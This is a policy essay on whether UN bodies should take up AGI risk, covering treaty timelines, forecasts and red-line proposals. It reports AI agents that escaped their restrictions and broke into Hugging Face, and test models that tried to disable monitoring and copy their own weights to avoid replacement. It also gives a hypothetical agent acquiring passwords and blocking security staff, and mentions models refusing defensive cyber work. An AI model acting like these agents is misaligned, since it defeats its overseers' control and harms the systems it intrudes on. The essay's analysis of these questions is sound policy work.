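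Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took the other side. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his position, AI's abilities surprise even its developers, so the history of other technologies is a poor guide to its risks. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if the technology is unlike earlier ones. Resilience also has a practical weakness, which its advocates admit, in that it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and power companies to do a great deal of ordinary work well. The same advocates consider the American government's record on this underwhelming.

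The July attack exposed a more serious gap. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Nobody had trusted OpenAI's agents with anything at Hugging Face. They got in during a test of an unreleased model, so rules that apply only to deployment would have come too late. The recovery fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the exposed credentials, tightened access to its machines and set up alerts that reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

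The attack also did not confirm the most extreme warnings. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sceptical review written before these incidents, breaks the prediction of human extinction into three steps: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. The agents did pursue a goal nobody had given them, but they killed no one, and their behaviour is no evidence for or against the first two steps.

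Narayanan has since made his position more conditional. In his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI. He also told an interviewer, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were a valid worry, though he still expected change to take decades.

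In September, Narayanan said Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads showed nothing close to an intelligence explosion. He noted that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it gives them chances to check what the AI is doing. A fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without those checks, could upset the balance. He called such a loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or limits on computing power.

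That is a large concession to the other camp, because the leading advocate of treating AI as normal is saying that governments should consider regulating now a loop that nobody has yet built. His framework remains a good default for most systems, and it rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology before it causes harm, but it no longer supports leaving frontier development off the agenda.

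### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

In a 2023 editorial examined in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later took a similar view. The committee thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, though it could not rule out a catastrophe.

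In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 members of the public in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

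People who read the catastrophic headlines rated AI's capability to cause catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

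The experiments are good evidence about what American and British adults feel after reading a few headlines, but they do not measure how diplomats use their time. A person can worry more about catastrophe without worrying less about bias, but diplomats who spend more time on one have less for the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as a refutation of the distraction claim. That is fair for public opinion, but it leaves open whether a foreign ministry with two AI specialists can cover both subjects.

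The 2026 schedule shows little sign that work on frontier AI in one body displaced work on weapons in another. The CCW group agreed its text 18 days before the Security Council met on frontier AI, and the weapons talks continued through the autumn. Russian and American resistance to binding rules held those talks back more than attention to frontier AI did, and that resistance began long before anyone worried about escaped AI agents.

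Displacement of autonomous weapons is more plausible in the Security Council. The Stimson Center reported that states frequently raised these weapons at the Council's open debate in September 2025, but it thought the topics ranged so widely that the Council needed a clearer focus. France supplied that focus a year later, and none of the four briefers' reported requests concerned weapons. Russia had argued in 2025 that the Council would duplicate work in other forums, including the Geneva talks, but its objection is weaker because it had held up those talks itself.

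Some prominent advocates press both subjects, as Guterres did in his speech to the General Assembly. The Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons, in 2017, and in 2023 it asked developers to pause training of the most powerful models. Campaigners on frontier risk also have a practical reason not to belittle current harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, but that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs or mental health. Weapons specialists at larger missions therefore have little to fear so far, though a small mission whose only disarmament diplomat also covers AI has more reason to worry.

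### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that talk of human extinction was hype that drew attention away from real harm. Companies could gain from such talk because it makes their products sound powerful, and therefore valuable, to investors. It could also lead to strict licensing that keeps smaller competitors out, and it may distract regulators from what the companies' current products do.

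After the July attack, some social-media users called it a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days. He found it more plausible that a company might present a security failure as proof of its product's power, but doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

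Hugging Face, the victim, reported the breach to law enforcement, which also counts against the stunt theory. But OpenAI did not have to open its records to outside investigators, as Platformer noted in August. A company that can choose when outsiders see its records still has a good deal of influence over what the public learns.

Concern within the companies now extends well beyond their chief executives. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July warning of a "real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so self-interest is a weaker explanation for their warning.

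Opponents of restrictions have financial interests too. Within days of the disclosure, the chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open models as a defence against attacks. Platformer regarded it mostly as lobbying. Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on open models, though Amodei says it does not want to ban them as a category. Because companies on both sides have a financial stake, a security body learns little about the danger by asking who profits from a warning. Asking who profits is more useful when a company proposes a remedy, because a licensing rule can respond to a real danger and still benefit the firms that can afford the licence.

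### When a threat justifies exceptional measures

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how an issue becomes a matter of security, a process they called securitisation. Someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a species. If the audience accepts this, it may also accept secrecy, emergency powers or force that ordinary politics would not allow. This can happen whether or not the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

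Once the Security Council determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter that a threat to the peace exists, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. If it made that determination about frontier AI, fifteen governments would gain authority over a technology that the other 178 UN members also use, and any of the five permanent members could veto a later attempt to end the measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the danger of securitisation without using the term. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that has not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal procedure. One of their examples is American policy on encryption software, which keeps messages secret. The government restricted its export, proposed back doors that would let officials read private communications, and opened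 a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Securitisation might also worsen rivalry between states, depending on what leaders say the threat is. Warning that a rival's AGI would end their country's independence strengthens the case for striking first, while warning that AGI could escape everyone's control makes winning the race less attractive. The second warning also carries some risk, because under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction a state would sabotage a rival's project if the rival seemed likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

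Evidence from 2026 does not suggest that warnings of catastrophe are the main source of rivalry. Trump dismissed such warnings but still described AI as a race. His government also agreed on an incident channel with China in the same week that the Council met to discuss loss of control.

Limiting the agenda to weapons would not avoid the problem either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that the military value of civilian AI will lead governments to restrict what researchers publish and where they travel. The theory is more useful for deciding how to handle a subject than for excluding it. The Council could ask states to report serious incidents without declaring a threat to the peace, and it could give any stronger measure an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to argue for it again.

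### Access first

For many governments, the most urgent problem with AI is that they don't have enough of it. According to the Stimson Center, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism" at the Council's 2025 debate, and Algeria said Africa must not become a "lab rat" for new technologies. A country with limited internet coverage may reasonably question why its diplomats should spend time on superintelligence.

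*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* sharpens the complaint by questioning why existential risk should rank above every other danger. It quotes one of its own authors accusing wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". But it also finds that a focus on immediate harms does not adequately describe the global South's position. The demand for fair access is therefore not an argument for concentrating on weapons, since a ban on autonomous weapons would not give Sierra Leone a data centre.

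Access and safety conflict less than they may seem to. AISI's tests suggested that the best models could attack small, poorly defended networks, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk. Poorer countries have fewer specialists to protect such places. The Medicare intrusion also showed that a model built in one country can enter a government system in another country that has no frontier developer. States without frontier developers therefore have a stronger claim to a say over frontier AI.

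These governments still have reason to fear that safety rules will become an excuse for withholding technology. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against a cyberattack because American models refused too much of the work. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made limits on the American models' cyber abilities a condition of release. A hospital in Freetown under the same kind of attack would face the same refusals and have far less expertise to find a substitute. More of these governments would probably support an agenda item on frontier AI if it included help defending their networks and access to the incident reports.

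## The case for putting AGI on the agenda now

Most people who want AGI on the agenda accept that weapons and hacking tools already in use deserve attention too. But they argue that AGI can't wait, because treaties take a long time and some failures would be permanent. They also argue that rules for narrow systems would not cover AGI, and that security bodies have a duty to prevent threats as well as respond to them. They expect states to agree more easily before one of them is far ahead.

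Nine experts made much of this case in May 2025, in a report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly.

### The report of May 2025

The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly and cannot bind states or put an item on the Assembly's agenda. In April 2025 it was still hoping the Assembly would let it take part as an observer, according to the declaration that Galbavy (2025) sent to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*. Some press coverage overstated the report's authority. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, for example, attributed the warning to the United Nations.

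Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project chaired the panel. The other members were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Renan Araujo of Brazil, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea, Lan Xue of China, Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria, José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. All of them thought AGI might well arrive this decade, according to the report's Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025). Their agreement is weak evidence about timing, because the panel included no prominent sceptic and the Council had instructed it to "stress the urgency of addressing AGI issues as soon as possible", as quoted in dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025).

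The panel thought the risks of current AI came mainly from people misusing it, whereas AGI could also make and carry out harmful plans by itself. It named six outcomes to avoid:

- a loss of human oversight that nobody can reverse;
- weapons of mass destruction, including large swarms of autonomous weapons under AGI's control;
- powerful cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical systems;
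- an extreme concentration of wealth and power, with conflict over who controls AGI;
- existential risks, from misuse or from systems that seek power for themselves;
- the loss of AGI's benefits, such as new medicines, through poor management.

Several of these overlap with the agenda on systems in use. A state can want rules on drone swarms or attacks on hospitals without believing in AGI.

The panel asked for a General Assembly session on AGI to consider four further proposals. A global observatory would track research and warn governments early. An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. A framework convention would set red lines for developers and define levels of risk and the action each requires, from technical standards and licences to joint research facilities. Finally, a study would examine whether the UN needs an AGI agency, perhaps one like the International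 Atomic Energy Agency.

Certification is the least developed of these. The report's entry on it only repeats an earlier sentence about the need for robust governance and does not explain who would certify what. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) later added that certifiers should verify that an AGI shares human values and does not deceive people. But the panel had written that leading developers had no viable way to prevent the risks with high confidence, so an honest certifier would probably have to refuse every application.

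### What happened to the recommendations

The panel had submitted its report to the Assembly's president by 28 May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). In September the Council dined with the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, and discussed AGI among other priorities. Glenn wrote afterwards that briefings for member states were being arranged (*Mini Trip Report*, 2025). In March 2026 more than thirty academics and campaigners repeated the request for a special session in an open letter (The Club of Rome, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, 2026). Two months later, Glenn still listed the session among matters "for discussion".

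| Recommendation | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Special session of the Assembly | No session appears to have taken place |
| Global observatory | None, though the UN's scientific panel does part of the work |
| Certification | No UN system exists |
| Framework convention | The Future of Life Institute is working on a draft, but states have not begun negotiations |
| Study of an agency | Supporters have proposed a resolution to set up a committee for it |

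The campaign for a special session may have sent its open letter to the wrong people. The letter went to the Secretary-General, the Assembly's president and the heads of the scientific panel, none of whom can call a session on their own authority. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls one when the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 governments) requests it. Supporters had already tried one letter, The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which had 230 signatories.

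The scientific panel is the closest thing to an observatory. The Assembly appointed its forty members in February 2026, after the United States requested a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel can report to the Assembly up to twice a year. Its first assessment covered seven fields, including security, the economy and child safety, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), but AGI was not one of them. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told Glenn that it had no working group on AGI, although one group studied misalignment. An observatory would also need current information from developers, whereas the panel's assessments synthesise existing research.

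Instead of certification, Guterres proposed a broader AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight in September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). UN members already disagree over modest texts that would require far less of them than a convention on AGI. In November, an Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Both the United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

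### How long treaties take

Glenn and his fellow panellists argued for beginning at once, partly because AGI might arrive before 2030 and states would need years to build institutions for it. The history of arms control supports the claim that institutions take years to build, with some important exceptions.

| Agreement | Work began | States adopted or signed it | In force | Time to adoption or signature |
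|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 10 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 13 years |
| Autonomous weapons under the CCW | 2014 | Not before 2028 | – | At least 14 years |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | About 14 months |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | 1986 | 1986 | 1986 | 5 months |

These durations depend on when one starts counting. Ireland first proposed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not present their own drafts until 1965. Once both wanted a treaty, agreeing on one took three years. For chemical weapons, the count here starts when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group. Much of the time after that went on negotiating inspections, which made the treaty slower to write but more useful. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil,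 Barnett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this treaty, which has inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme.

Talks on autonomous weapons are the slowest. After the latest extension, Brazil's ambassador complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

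The two fast agreements got around the usual obstacles. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the CCW, where any state could block them, and wrote a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. The Chernobyl disaster created the political will for the notification convention, and much of the drafting was already done because negotiators could draw on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

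### A ten-year negotiation against the forecasts

Ten years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long it would take to negotiate an AGI treaty that has serious inspections and includes the major powers. If negotiations began in 2027, states would sign it around 2037. Whether that is soon enough depends on which forecast one believes, and forecasters are not all predicting the same event.

The earliest date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. They presented it as a plausible course of events, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo said he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead in April 2026, estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four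 to four and a half months. If that pace lasted, it would make an earlier date more likely.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has separate questions on when "weakly general" and "general" AI will arrive. A weakly general AI has to pass a set of tests that includes a conversation, a school mathematics exam and a video game. For general AI, a single system must pass a harder conversation test and assemble a model car, so a delay in robotics would delay the date this happens.

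The Forecasting Research Institute sets the highest standard for AGI, defining it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 2047.

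| Forecast | What arrives | Central date | A treaty signed in 2037 | Latest start for a ten-year treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence | End of 2027 | 10 years late | 2017 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | 9 years late | 2018 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | 7 years late | 2020 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI, including robotics | October 2032 | 5 years late | 2022 |
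| Superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 10 years early | 2037 |
| Experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 13 years early | 2040 |

The last column subtracts ten years from the central date, but doesn't include the time needed for enough states to ratify. If that took four years, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, even someone who expects AGI in 2050 should want negotiations to begin by 2036.

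Starting in 2027 is too late for the first four forecasts and early for the other two. It would be just in time if AGI arrived between about 2037 and 2041, but none of these forecasts has its central date in that range. This is a problem for many of the people who make the lead-time argument. Sam Altman moved his estimate from 2030 to 2028, according to Glenn's slides, and anyone who agrees with him should be asking for something much faster than a treaty. Glenn seems to recognise this, since he told an audience in November 2025 that states should complete the whole programme in three years. States have moved that fast before only after a shock or without the major powers.

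However, an expert whose median date for AGI is 2050 may still see a fair chance of it by 2040, and would then have a reason to start now as insurance. The institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the 2050 median assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, and half of it falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent.

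The forecasts support preparation more than a full negotiation. Officials could draft definitions, testing methods and notification rules now, and would waste little effort if AGI is decades away. If it is close, or if another incident suddenly makes governments willing to act, they would have a text to work from, as they did after Chernobyl.

### Failures that nobody can correct

The panel of May 2025 feared that people would not get a second attempt at controlling AGI. If they lost control of self-improving systems that ran essential infrastructure, they might be unable to restore reliable oversight. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers even though states signed it 23 years after Hiroshima.

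Safety rules usually follow accidents. Investigators study a plane crash, regulators change the rules, and later aircraft are safer. Hugging Face could likewise repair its defences after the July attack. Learning from accidents fails if the first serious one leaves people unable to respond. In the press release for the March letter, Paul Shrivastava, co-president of the Club of Rome, which studies long-term global problems, argued that the window for effective action has narrowed dramatically by the time a threat is undeniable.

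Economists have a more precise version of the argument. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision cannot be undone, and better information may arrive later, it is worth giving up some benefit now to keep other options open. By this reasoning, a government could justify delaying a dangerous step even if it thought disaster unlikely, provided it learned something from the delay.

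If probability did not matter, almost any imagined catastrophe could justify almost any precaution. Restrictions can also have permanent effects, as when a patient dies while regulators hold back a useful medical system. The panel counted the loss of such benefits among its six dangers.

The panel's evidence for its fifth danger was weaker than its wording suggests. The panel wrote that researchers had already observed goals of self-preservation in frontier models, and cited a 2024 paper by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The researchers gave each model a goal, then let it discover that its developers planned to monitor or replace it. Some models tried to disable the monitoring or copy what they took to be their own weights. This is worrying, but the models were protecting a goal the researchers had just given them, in a situation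 designed to elicit such behaviour, so the experiment does not show that they had self-preservation as a goal in itself.

The possibility of an irreversible AGI failure is a good reason to watch for early signs of one and to keep the ability to shut systems down, because both measures are useful under many forecasts and easy to abandon later. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban or a powerful new agency, because those would also be hard to undo.

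### Prevention as part of the mandate

The first article of the UN Charter lists "the prevention and removal of threats to the peace" among the organisation's purposes. Glenn says the UN was built precisely for a challenge like AGI, and France made a similar argument when it brought frontier AI to the Security Council. The Council has acted on dangers that had not yet materialised, as it did when it adopted resolution 1540 in 2004, although no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon.

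But a mandate that includes prevention allows the Council to discuss AGI without ranking it above other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change, that can also threaten peace. The Council can also discuss a subject for years without reaching a decision. Britain used its presidency to hold the Council's first debate on climate change in 2007, as it did for AI in 2023. In 2021, twelve of the fifteen members voted for a resolution on climate and security, but Russia vetoed it.

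The Center on International Cooperation quotes the American objection that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". This objection concerns what the Council might do after a discussion, and does not show that the subject lies outside the Council's remit.

A gap between the existing forums strengthens the mandate argument in practice. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in July 2026, with representatives of 170 countries. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Guterres pointed out there that the dialogue covers only civilian AI, although the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield. The CCW covers only weapons. When a civilian company's agents break into another country's government systems, the break-in is neither a weapons issue nor an ordinary civilian policy issue. Somebody should be responsible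 for that case, whether or not the agents amount to AGI.

Baerbock, speaking mainly about protecting children, told the same meeting that governments need not wait for all 193 members to agree on a structure before acting together. By the same reasoning, a group of willing states could start sharing warnings about frontier systems while the larger bodies argue over jurisdiction.

### Systems that choose their own steps

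A rule for a narrow system usually limits a specific function. For example, a state might limit which targets an autonomous weapon can attack, and where and for how long it can operate. This works because engineers can list nearly everything the system can do, and inspectors can test each item.

The method fails when a system receives a broad goal and works out the steps itself. Suppose a ministry tells an agent to reduce delays at a port. The agent might rewrite the timetable, but it might also seek the shipping companies' private schedules, then a password to access them, then a way to stop security staff from cancelling the password. The ministry did not ask for the last three steps, and a rule about port-scheduling software would not mention them. Russell has long warned that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal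 if it is off.

The Club of Rome's March 2026 *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* draws the line between current AI and AGI in the wrong place. It describes current AI as serving limited purposes, such as medical diagnosis or writing reports, and says advanced AGI would rewrite its own code and form objectives beyond human control. Four months later, OpenAI's agents, which fell short of most definitions of AGI, chose their own steps leading to the attack on Hugging Face. Even much simpler programs can surprise their makers. In 2016, OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

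Existing law also covers more of this than the argument implies. Unauthorised access to a computer is illegal in most countries, no matter how the intruder came up with the idea. A developer can restrict an agent's accounts, tools and internet access without predicting its plans, but these restrictions only work if the agent can't get around them, and OpenAI's agents got around theirs.

The objection to rules that sort systems by intended purpose is still sound. It applies to general-purpose agents today, so a body can act on it without waiting for AGI. A rule could cover any agent that works for long periods with access to important systems, whatever task its operator had in mind. Glenn's slides quote a stricter test from the head of Microsoft AI, under which people should shut a system down when it can improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without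 human involvement. If regulators waited for all four, however, the system might already be hard to switch off.

### Agreement before anyone is ahead

Two states that do not know which of them will win a race have a reason to agree on sharing the prize. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth nothing, and an agreement is worth 60 to each. A state does better with the agreement if

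*S* > *p* × (1 − *d*) × *W*,

where *S* is the value of the agreement, *W* the value of winning, *p* the state's chance of winning if the race ends safely, and *d* the chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With even chances and no risk of disaster, racing is worth 50 and both states should agree. If one state's chance rises to 90 per cent, racing is worth 90 to it and it will refuse. On these invented numbers, the time to negotiate is before anyone pulls ahead.

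The Baruch Plan of 1946 tested whether states could agree on nuclear controls after one of them had already built the bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch proposed on behalf of the United States that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

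This fits the argument, because the leader would not disarm first and the state that was behind would not accept inspections that kept it there. But Hatz reports that historians and policy researchers have identified several other causes, including growing Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. With so many causes, this one failure cannot show that the plan would have succeeded if Baruch had presented it earlier.

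An earlier attempt came in 1944, before anyone had an atomic bomb, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control. They refused because they expected to get the bomb first. In the inequality, *p* was already high. An early start helps only if the likely winner is unsure that it will win.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts against the argument more directly, since states agreed on it after five countries had acquired the bomb, and it let those five keep their weapons. Fear can also make an agreement better than racing, as uncertainty does in the first example. If the leading state has a 90 per cent chance of winning but sees a 40 per cent chance of disaster, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100, or 54, which is again less than the agreement is worth. In The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General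 Intelligence*, Glenn similarly argues that shared fear of an AGI race should lead to agreements, as shared fear of a nuclear race once did. Guterres also compared AI with the Cold War, when rivals found ways to reduce misunderstandings and manage escalation, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*.

In 2026 the United States and China do not share that fear equally. Trump's speeches suggest a high *p* and a low *d*. The two governments have still agreed to set up an incident channel, perhaps because neither has to give up its position to do so.

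Any larger agreement would raise Baruch's problem of order again. Beijing could object, as Moscow did in 1946, to a treaty that froze development at today's level, because it would preserve the American lead. Washington would not accept a treaty that stopped only the most advanced developers until others caught up. Equal duties that begin on the same day, such as reporting serious incidents or testing new models before wide use, would avoid some of these objections, although a country with more advanced models would still have more to reveal.

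## Defining agenda items by capability, and checking compliance

The proposals to keep to systems already in use and to start work on AGI both define agenda items by type of system. A third option is to define them by an ability or a use, such as "software that breaks into defended networks without human help" or "weapons that choose human targets". Any resulting rule would apply whether the system was a specialised tool, a general-purpose model or an AGI. Delegates could avoid defining AGI, but they would have to agree on a test and on how to check that other countries comply.

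### Agreement without shared reasons

The idea grew out of a division among researchers. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) described two seemingly separate communities, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on less certain ones such as machines with broad superhuman abilities. The paper argued that these problems are connected, because current policies and collaborations could affect what happens much later. That is a good reason for the two groups to read each other's work, but it does not show that both could support the same rule.

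Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems being studied are, how soon their effects will come, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. In one of their examples, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon, and the two actually disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and useful now. Diplomats can talk past each other in the same way, for example when an ambassador responds to a proposal to test today's models for hacking ability by saying that AGI is decades away.

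Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted clearer distinctions but left open what the two groups might do together. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the groups make "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from constitutional law for agreements that settle what to do and leave aside why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems when the underlying dispute will not end soon. One precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. Stix and Maas thought this approach could work in four areas, including the regulation of military AI.

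A test of whether a model can hack without human help could attract the same kind of support. A health minister might want it because criminals lock hospitals out of their computers, and a general might want it because an intrusion could look like an act of war. A researcher worried about AGI might want it because a model that can break into networks may also be able to escape the network it runs on.

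Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has settled how far they extend. This one would probably break down over what to do when a model passes the test. The researcher might want the developer to stop, the minister might be content with filters on the public version, and the general might want the model for his own forces. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy, or settle on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development" when a certification scheme with named safety tests would have given people something specific to do.

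Stix and Maas were writing about scholars, who disagree mostly about evidence and values. Governments also have interests, so a state with a large weapons programme may accept everything its critics believe about the risks and still refuse to give the weapons up. An incompletely theorized agreement would be more useful where governments fear different things. According to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, governments' perceptions of AI's risks differ sharply, particularly between developed and developing countries.

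### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to turn this approach into diplomacy is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the General Assembly in September 2025. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is close. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

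The campaign gives examples without endorsing any of them, and divides them into uses and behaviours. The uses include handing nuclear launch authority to AI, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. The behaviours include self-replicating without human authorisation and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Another example would forbid systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them.

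Some of these examples are much closer to a workable rule than others. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is fairly clear. The campaign says the United States and China have already agreed on the principle, but their understanding in Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the campaign's version also covers "critical command-and-control decisions". The campaign's cyber example would forbid the uncontrolled release of agents that find and exploit unknown flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces" defenders' repairs. To apply that rule, an official would have to know which defenders and flaws to consider, and over what period.

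The campaign hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or willing governments would issue a statement launching them. By late November no government appeared to have begun either. The organisers had held six workshops in five countries, and the same six dangers came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This shows agreement on topics, which is much easier to reach than agreement on limits. On autonomous weapons, the CCW's members settled for two more years of talks.

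Governments have begun to refer to capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 22 September twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, proposed that UN members "explore" a new institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

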